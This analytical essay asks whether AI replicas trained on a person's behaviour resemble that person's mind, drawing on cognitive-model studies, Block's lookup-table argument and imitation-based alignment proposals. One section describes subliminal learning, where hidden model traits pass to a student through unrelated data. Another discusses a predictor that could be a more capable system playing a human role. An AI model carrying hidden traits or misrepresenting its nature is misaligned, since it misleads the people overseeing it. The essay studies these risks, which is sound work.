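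A harder test is whether a model shares human limits. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and found it very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025), writing in Science, reports that it can recall far too many digits for a human. We'd expect this from a language model, which can look back at every digit in its prompt. A person has to hold the digits in mind, so a model that never forgets them must be doing something different.

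The evidence from brain scans is more interesting. In an earlier study, 94 people each made 300 choices in a game while in a scanner. In the usual version, the player picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to another planet otherwise. The player then picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Binz and colleagues fed the same sessions to Centaur and recorded the activity inside its network. For each person and brain region, they used part of the data to find the weighted sum of this activity that best predicted the brain activity, then tested it on the rest.

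Centaur's activity predicted the brain scans better than Llama's did at every layer tested, although neither model had learned from brain data. The correlation peaked at about 0.37. In a second study, where five people read sentences, the improvement over Llama was tiny (0.007) and not significant at any single layer.

Training on choices brought the network's activity somewhat closer to the brain's, at least in the game. But the match may only show that both represent the same facts, such as whether the last alien gave a reward. Centaur's internal variables predicted brain activity much better than those of a conventional psychological model, which suggests that Centaur contains something the conventional model lacks. However, Centaur also has far more variables, which gave the regression more ways to fit the brain data.

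Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that such results are easy to get without any human-like process. They gave written material about the game to general-purpose models that had not been fine-tuned on Psych-101, and got losses between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur. But the material listed which aliens would pay out in the current round, which no participant could know. When they removed this information, two of the models had losses of 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing.

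Da Pelo and colleagues' brain comparison has a similar weakness. They asked models to write down the activity of 14 brain regions for each choice, and the results correlated with real activity at up to 0.93. But the prompt included an example of typical activity, and because some regions are always more active than others, a model could score well by repeating that example every time. They acknowledge this, and that their figure isn't comparable with Centaur's 0.37. The experiment shows that a high correlation can mean very little, but it doesn't show that this is true of Centaur's.

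Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur against theories of how people play the game. It met one of four requirements, keeping information available between the two choices. It failed the others because its parameters don't change during play, its memory has no human-like limit, and it has no explicit calculation of where each spaceship is likely to go. The point about memory is convincing, but the other two are less so. A network with fixed parameters can still update what it represents as the prompt grows, and they didn't look inside Centaur for an implicit version of the calculation.

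### Prediction as a ceiling for theories

An opaque model can help explain behaviour even if it works nothing like a person. If it predicts people's choices better than a theory does, the choices contain regularities missing from the theory. Researchers can improve the theory by studying the cases where the model is right and the theory is wrong. This method is called scientific regret minimisation.

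Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. Some experts were more reliable than others. From the transcripts, an AI model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This strategy fitted people's choices better than the three theories in the original study. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, it scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so the strategy still left a lot unexplained.

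In the choices that only Centaur predicted well, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of two rules, one that counts all experts equally and one that gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The new theory scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable like product B. Counting gives B the win by 2 to 1. With 70% of the weight on the second rule, the scores are

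$$A: \; 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1, \qquad B: \; 0.7 \times 0.375 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.86$$

and A wins.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple rules rather than adding up the ratings with a weight for each expert. The fit alone doesn't establish this, because if the theory averages the scores as above, it gives the same result as a single sum with weights of 1, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875. The two descriptions are weakly equivalent, so Centaur helped find a better formula for the choices without showing which steps people follow.

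Oh and Gobet asked how large a model needs to be for this purpose. They trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. For new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.19 on average, while increasing the model's size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters lowered it by only 0.02. With enough trainable parameters added, the 0.6-billion model matched their reproduction of Centaur, which is more than 100 times larger.

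They take this as a sign that the models are close to the limit of how well people's choices can be predicted, with the remaining errors coming from randomness in those choices. That is plausible, but all the models learned from the same data by the same method, so they could also be missing the same patterns. Oh and Gobet accept that the limit may come from the method. A model's score shows that people are at least that predictable, and a better model could still raise the estimate.

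On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the models were far from any performance ceiling. The eight models compared most closely had losses of 0.79 to 1.03, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 on familiar experiments, and larger models did better. A researcher with a new kind of experiment therefore can't assume that such a model shows how much is left to explain.

A replica could help in the same way with one person. If the Allaire skill kept predicting his decisions better than his colleagues' theory that he avoids regulatory risk, they could look at the decisions the theory gets wrong. Psych-101 can't show how well this would work, because no participant appears in more than one experiment.

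### A simulated rat

Animal studies can go further because researchers can record from inside the brain while the animal behaves freely. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) filmed rats and recorded neurons in the motor cortex and part of the striatum, two areas involved in movement. They then built a realistic rat body in a physics simulator and trained a neural network to make it copy the real rats' movements.

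The network had to find the forces that would produce a required movement, given the current state of the body. Engineers call this problem inverse dynamics. The training did not reward the network for resembling a brain.

The network's internal activity predicted the activity of the rats' neurons better than any feature of the rats' movements did. Some similarity between brain and network was inevitable because both were producing the same movements. But if the similarity came only from the movements, measurements of the movements should have predicted the neurons' activity just as well. The network's internal variability also predicted how the neurons' variability changed across behaviours.

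This is decent evidence that these brain areas help to solve the same problem as the network, but it is still a correlation and doesn't show that they solve it by the same steps. The study also had an advantage that replicas of people lack, because the simulated rat had a body much like a real rat's, and the physics of moving that body restricts which solutions will work. A language model that imitates somebody's emails shares no comparable body or physical problem with that person.

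### Flies with silenced neurons

In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (2024), Benjamin Cowley and colleagues used interventions to study courtship in male fruit flies. A courting male follows the female and sings by vibrating a wing, guided largely by what he sees. Visual information reaches his central brain through a few dozen types of neuron. The researchers silenced a different type in each group of males and recorded how the group's courtship changed.

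They then trained a network to predict a male's movement and song from what he saw. The information had to pass through a narrow layer with one unit for each of these types of neuron. Whenever the training data came from flies with one type silenced, the researchers switched off the corresponding unit. In the notation of the cloning loss, they minimised something like

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k} \sum_{(x,a) \in D_k} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x;\ \text{unit } k \text{ off})$$

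where $D_k$ is the data from flies with type $k$ silenced, and $D_0$ comes from normal flies with every unit on.

Suppose a fly's turning speed of 10 is the sum of two signals, 6 from one type of neuron and 4 from another. A network that sends all 10 through its first unit imitates a normal fly perfectly. But when the researchers silence the second type of neuron, the real fly's speed drops to 6, while the network's stays at 10 even with its second unit switched off. To predict both normal flies and flies with silenced neurons, the network has to get 6 from its first unit and 4 from its second, as the fly does from its neurons.

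Cowley and colleagues then compared the units with recordings of real neurons, which they had not used to train the network. The units predicted the neurons' responses better than units in networks trained without the matching interventions. In the trained network, combinations of neuron types controlled courtship, including types that researchers had linked to other behaviours. Earlier work had suggested that each type detects one feature and triggers one behaviour.

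This is much stronger evidence about mechanism than a good imitation of normal flies, because it rules out many networks that match normal behaviour. But each unit stands for a whole group of neurons, so the method shows what the group does, not how its members do it. If two types can fill in for each other, silencing one at a time may also miss what they do. Researchers also can't improve a model of Jeremy Allaire this way, because they can't silence chosen neurons in him.

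Recordings alone can also reveal structure if there are enough of them. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model that learned to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to videos. The model also accurately predicted anatomical cell types and connections between neurons. But it learned from brain activity, not from behaviour.

### Can outputs carry hidden traits?

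A person's outputs may contain more information about their inner workings than anyone can see in them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found an example in language models (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025). They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had this "teacher" write lists of numbers. They removed any lists that didn't fit a strict format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. Numbers from a teacher without the preference didn't have this effect.

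Cloud and colleagues saw the trait pass to the student only when both models began from the same base model. This is evidence against the idea that the numbers contain some subtle reference to owls, because another capable model should have been able to pick up such a reference.

They also proved that a shared starting point makes this kind of transfer likely. Suppose both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and learning to like owls moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. The teacher's outputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how much each output depends on each parameter. If the student learns to match those outputs and the loss is the squared error, its first step is in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

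$$\Delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Usually it moves a little towards the teacher, and the preference for owls comes along with the ability to write similar numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, its own $J$ is different and this guarantee disappears.

A brain and a language model start from different places and don't even have the same kind of parameters, so there is no reason to expect a replica trained on Allaire's messages to acquire his hidden traits in this way. It can still learn about traits that show in his writing, and about traits that tend to accompany those in other people. But if he has a motive that leaves no recognisable trace in his messages, the replica can't learn it, even if it imitates the messages perfectly.

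But if some of the messages in Allaire's record began as drafts by an AI model, and the replica runs on the same base model, fine-tuning on them could give the replica that model's traits instead of his. Someone reading the messages might not notice.

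## Whether an accurate replica must contain a mind like its subject's

A replica that answered every message exactly as Jeremy Allaire would might still not have a mind. It might also need abilities that Allaire doesn't have. The argument that a replica could be mindless is decades older than language models, while the argument that it could need extra abilities comes from thinking about how engineers train those models.

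### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. His argument has five premises:

1. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, because there are finitely many things a person can type in that time.
2. In principle, a large team could list every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might write them as a particular person would, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
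3. A very simple machine could use this list to converse. When somebody types a sentence, it finds a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. After the person's next sentence, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.
4. This machine can therefore respond sensibly to anything anyone types for an hour.
5. The machine isn't intelligent.

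So being able to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, by which Block means having thought or reason at all. Whether a system is intelligent must depend partly on how it produces its responses.

The Aunt Bertha machine is close to a perfect behavioural replica. Block admits he hasn't shown that a lookup table could match a real person, but says it would make no difference to his argument if the team worked out her exact replies from a theory of her psychology.

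The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it shows belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Once we know this, we stop treating his moves as evidence that he is clever.

Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, without any programmers. So it must be unintelligent because its processing is so simple. This seems right to the extent that the machine never works anything out. If somebody asks it for 5 + 7, it prints "12" without adding.

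Block thinks a mind can work differently from a human one. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do, but whose psychology works differently from ours. He argues that it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. An accurate replica could therefore be like the Martians, with a mind that works differently from its subject's, or like the lookup table, with no mind at all.

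Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, the example supports a kind of behaviourism. A replica that behaved like a person in every relevant way would then be intelligent, whatever went on inside it.

It is hard to say what is wrong with the machine's behaviour, though. It can't discuss this morning's news, but neither could a castaway. It has nothing to say after an hour, but people have a limit too, since no human could keep talking for 500 years. A defender of Ben-Yami's position could reply that people would be able to go on indefinitely if they didn't age or run out of memory. Block objects to this kind of reply because it relies on claims about people's inner mechanisms, such as their memory, and a strict behaviourist wanted to avoid such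 claims.

### Why no real replica is a table

The table would be impossibly large. Suppose the other person sends 100 messages of ten words each, using a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. The number of possible sequences is

$$1{,}000^{100 \times 10} = 10^{3000}$$

and the machine needs a reply ready for each of them. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much. Block's own estimate, for 100 meaningful sentences of 20 words, is $10^{1500}$ conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

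In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants that the machine is logically possible, but argues that a fairly short conversation can show that we aren't dealing with such a machine.

Shieber's argument begins with sampling. Suppose a judge picks $k$ sequences of questions at random, and the machine responds sensibly to at least three quarters of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences, the chance of doing this well would be below $e^{-k/16}$, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. The judge can therefore draw conclusions about conversations that never took place, and a lookup table would need entries for those conversations too.

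Next, Shieber works out how long a table could last. He takes English to carry about 5 bits of information per word, so there are roughly $2^{5n}$ conversations of $n$ words. A generous upper limit on what the whole universe could store is $10^{200}$ bits. A table of that size runs out at about

$$n = \frac{\log_2 10^{200}}{5} \approx 133 \text{ words}$$

which is less than a minute of speech. Doubling the storage adds a fifth of a word. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of $10^{1000}$, the table runs out after about 800 words.

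Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounts for the time signals take to cross such a large memory, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A table that filled a sphere one mile in radius, with a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, could sustain less than six seconds of conversation.

By the same formula, a language model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters would run out of space after about eight words if it worked purely as a table. A replica that can talk for an hour about anything must therefore compress its replies, calculating them from something far shorter than a list of them.

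This conclusion depends on the judge being free to say anything. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program fooled people in short conversations by imitating a psychiatrist with about 200 lines of code. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block suggests that a modest table combined with such tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. A large set of stored answers could also be enough for a replica that handles only routine enquiries.

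### Why compression need not copy the subject's method

If a person can add any two numbers below a million, a table of their answers would have $10^{12}$ entries. A program that adds column by column and carries the tens needs only a few lines, and so does one that converts the numbers to binary, adds them and converts the result back. Both programs greatly compress the table, but at most one of them adds the way the person does.

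Block's Martians differ from us in a similar way. One machine could draw conclusions from English sentences using rules that apply directly to English. Another could first translate each sentence into a logical language, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translating. Either design is far smaller than a table of conclusions.

The length of a description also depends on what the system already contains. A language model, for example, may be able to represent Allaire compactly as a typical finance executive with certain differences. But Allaire can decide on a partnership without comparing himself with other executives.

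Still, a compressed replica that adds correctly without storing the sums must have some general way of adding, so Block's reason for dismissing the table doesn't apply to it. Block thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing, but says he can't specify what that is. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails, and accepts that some other argument might show that passing the test isn't enough.

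Block once went further than the table, suggesting that even a robot that used an accurate description of your psychology to work out what you would do arguably wouldn't be thinking. That would count against many replicas that compress very well. But according to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this suggestion went too far.

### Why prediction can demand more than being the person

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a person can take more ability than being that person. Suppose somebody asks you to make up nonsense words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". This takes no skill, because whatever you come up with is a human answer. A model trained with the cloning loss has a much harder task, because it is scored on the probability it gave to "mongo" before you said it. If it treats 50,000 words as equally likely, its loss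 on that word is 10.8. To reduce the loss to 1.6, it must give "mongo" a probability of 20%, which would require knowing things about you that you don't know yourself.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the subject writes lines like "3,599 = 59 × 61" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A program that only has to produce such lines can do the same. But a program that is given "3,599 =" and has to predict the rest must find the factors. With large enough primes, no language model can do this, although the subject's task is still easy.

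The examples depend on the difference between producing one plausible action and giving the probability of each possible action. Suppose we had a perfect simulation of the subject. Running it once would produce one plausible reply. To find the probability of a particular reply, we could run it $n$ times and count. If the true probability is $p$ and small, the typical error, as a share of $p$, is about

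$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

We'd need 100 million runs to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million reply to within about 10%. Ordinary sentences are often even less likely. If each word in a ten-word sentence has a 20% chance of following the words before it, the whole sentence has a probability of about 1 in 10 million.

Predicting one word at a time by simulating the subject would still take many runs. To find out how the subject would finish a given sentence, we'd have to discard every run in which the simulation began the sentence differently. A predictor that gets these probabilities right without so many runs must use a more efficient method than simulating the subject.

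Yudkowsky compares an accurate predictor of your behaviour to an actress who knows you well enough to guess your mistakes and make them on stage. Her performance doesn't show that she is as prone to error as you are. Many replicas can't reproduce their subjects' mistakes in this way. For example, some gave the right number of African countries in the United Nations when their subjects had guessed wrong.

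Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking as humans do, because their task is different and harder. Several commenters on the essay disputed that it is harder, since a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Predicting text almost perfectly is harder than anything people do, but predicting it moderately well may not be. Yudkowsky accepted a reading of his claim in which the task simply leaves room to improve beyond human ability, as chess and most other tasks do.

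On that reading, the argument shows that a replica won't necessarily stop at its subject's level of ability as it gets more accurate. An extremely accurate one could be a more capable system that plays the subject as a role. The argument doesn't show that any existing replica is more capable than its subject. Even the chess replicas, which are among the most accurate, mispredict over 40% of moves.

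### Imitating trusted people as a route to safe AI

This matters for a proposal to make advanced AI safe by having it imitate people we trust. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) reports that Michael K. Cohen and Marcus Hutter have argued that imitation learning probably wouldn't threaten humanity's existence. The basic reason, as *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) points out, is that a system that aims to imitate its human mentor should mostly act only as the mentor would.

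We can express the idea as a bound. Let $E$ be a disaster, and suppose the replica never makes any course of events more than $c$ times as likely as it would be with the trusted person in charge. Then

$$P_{\text{replica}}(E) \le c \times P_{\text{person}}(E)$$

If the person would cause the disaster with a probability of one in a million and $c$ is 2, the replica would cause it with a probability of at most two in a million. Nobody needs to list the possible disasters in advance, which is an advantage over giving an AI a goal and trying to foresee how it could go wrong.

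Ordinary behavioural cloning doesn't guarantee such a bound. Suppose a replica gives a 1% probability to something the person would never do, and scales down its other probabilities to match. Its loss rises by only $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01 per decision, but the chance that it takes that action at least once grows with each decision. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) addresses a more realistic setting, in which the environment never resets, even after a mistake. It proves bounds on the imitator's errors that hold after a finite time, not just in the long run.

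Imitation may also fail to produce an AI useful enough to compete. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* doesn't expect an imitator to outperform its mentor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a model to predict people who might exist under some stated condition and be more capable than anyone in its data. This still wouldn't yield abilities beyond those of any conceivable human, and it relies even more heavily on prediction, the task that worries Yudkowsky.

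### Wyeth's plan to withhold brain data gradually

Wyeth hopes to make an imitation of a trusted person more capable by running it faster. The plan rests on the view that a typical digital copy of a person would care at least a little about the original, and that some people and their copies could have nearly the same aims.

Wyeth accepts Yudkowsky's argument that imitating a person is harder than simulating them, and that training might therefore produce something inside the network that is cleverer than the person. Nobody could then count on it to behave like the person in new situations. Wyeth proposes making the prediction easier by giving the network recordings from the person's brain and body, as well as what the person sees and hears.

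With fresh recordings, the network could succeed just by detecting an action that the brain had already chosen, which wouldn't teach it much about the person. So the trainers would supply older and older recordings. The network would then have to work out what the brain would do in the time since the latest recording, whether that is a second or an hour. The result would fall between a behavioural replica and a structural emulation, because the network learns from brain data but nobody maps the brain's parts.

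The plan depends on the fact that prediction and simulation take the same effort when the subject is deterministic, meaning that their state and inputs fix what they do next. A simulation then gives the same action on every run, so one run, rather than millions, is enough to show that this action has a probability of 1 and all others 0.

For the person who accepts 75% of lunch invitations, the best prediction from the invitation alone is a 75% chance of acceptance. A recording of the person's brain as they read it might show that they have a meeting and are about to refuse, which makes a refusal almost certain. Wyeth hopes that training will not favour an actress over a simulation when prediction is this close to perfect.

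That seems reasonable while the recordings are recent, but as they get older, small gaps in the data leave more of the person's behaviour uncertain, and calculating probabilities again takes extra computation. Removing an actress's advantage also doesn't guarantee a simulation, since a network could still predict the same actions by another method. The brain recordings do help because, as with the flies whose neurons researchers silenced, a model that has to fit evidence about the inside of the system has fewer ways to predict correctly by the wrong method.

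Wyeth considers the outside world the biggest obstacle. If the person received a phone call after the last recording, the network needs the caller's words as input. Otherwise it has to predict the caller as well, and perhaps whatever led to the call. Training would need a very carefully constructed environment, and Wyeth isn't sure how difficult that would be. Wyeth also wants to train the network from scratch instead of starting from a large language model, so that if the other precautions fail, the network is unlikely to start out much cleverer than the person.

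The plan also needs the imitation to stay accurate under distribution shift. A critic of the proposal pointed out that this is a notorious problem in machine learning and doubted that there had been much progress. Wyeth replied that networks are getting better at it in practice and that researchers are beginning to understand why. But Wyeth doesn't claim that imitation with very large networks is safe by default, and notes that Cohen and colleagues were more pessimistic about generalisation in a later paper.

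Even a perfect imitation would drift from its subject once it had experiences of its own. At 100 times human speed, it would live through ten years in about 37 days. Another commenter, whose own values had changed over the past ten years, expected a fast copy to diverge quickly. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the changes in their values. The commenter was unconvinced, because the person endorsing the changes already has the new values. This objection seems strong, and it matters even more for safety, where the original person's approval is the reason for trusting the copy. Wyeth concedes that without countermeasures the copy would have to keep studying the original person to keep up with that person's goals.

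Choosing whom to imitate is also difficult. A faithful imitation of a ruthless person would be ruthless, and someone who is trustworthy in ordinary life may not remain trustworthy with far more power. Wyeth proposes imitating many people, so that the imitations could restrain one another as people do now. That would help only if no imitation became much more powerful than the rest.

### Whether a replica would feel anything

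Michael Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a system with the right inputs and outputs would be conscious, whatever connects them. For a brain, the inputs are the signals that have come in through its sensory neurons, and the outputs are the signals that leave through its motor neurons. Pelczar holds that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as a brain's has the same thoughts as that brain and, by a law of nature, the same experiences.

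In one version of Block's table, a computer replaces your brain. It looks up each pattern of signals from your senses in a spreadsheet, sends the listed signals to your muscles and then moves on to another sheet. If the spreadsheets made your body behave exactly as before, input-output views like Pelczar's imply that the computer would have a mind. Most philosophers who explain the mind by its functions would disagree, because they think the processing in between matters too. Block is stricter still and thinks biology may be essential.

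Even if Pelczar is right, we can't conclude that the Allaire skill has Allaire's experiences, because it matches only some of his text, which is a tiny part of what his brain takes in and sends out.

A more cautious view is that human-like behaviour is weak evidence of experience in a system built to imitate humans. Bayes' rule shows why. If $C$ means that the system is conscious and $B$ is the behaviour we observe, then

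$$\frac{P(C \mid B)}{P(\text{not } C \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid C)}{P(B \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

An injured dog is much more likely to yelp and guard its paw if it feels pain than if it doesn't, so the first fraction on the right is large. A replica trained on the messages of someone with a bad back will complain about its back whether or not it feels anything, so the fraction is close to 1 and the complaint barely changes the odds. The replica might still feel pain, but we'd have to look for evidence of that somewhere other than in the behaviour it learned to copy.

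### Whether a replica is a way to survive

*Sideloading* makes the boldest claim for replicas, that they were the only immortality technology that worked in 2024. Turchin and Sitelew point out that a sideload is cheap and available now, and that its text files are easy to copy and can run on better models later. Cryonics and life extension remain unproven.

But they also give the main objection, which is that if we could measure whether "it will be me", sideloading would score lower than every other route to immortality except cloning. A sideload's internal processes are nothing like a human's, and it presumably has no experiences. Sideloading "works" in the sense that something that talks rather like Turchin can keep running after his death, but the objection calls into question whether he would survive in any sense.

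*Sideloading* suggests treating the replica as another stage of life, like adulthood after childhood, since adults have also lost most of their early memories. The comparison is weak because a child grows into an adult, whereas Turchin was still alive while his replica was running. He could also have started two copies at once, and they couldn't both have been his next stage of life.

Even if a replica is not the person it copies, it could serve more modest purposes. It could look after the person's unfinished projects, or help to check their memories if doctors ever revived them from cryonic storage.

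Turchin and Sitelew also warn against changing our view of a replica when it suits us, such as by regarding it as almost ourselves when it speaks well but as just a program when it says it is afraid. Because improving a sideload means creating and shutting down many versions, they advise people to experiment only on replicas of themselves unless others consent, and to archive every conversation so that a later version could take in the memories.
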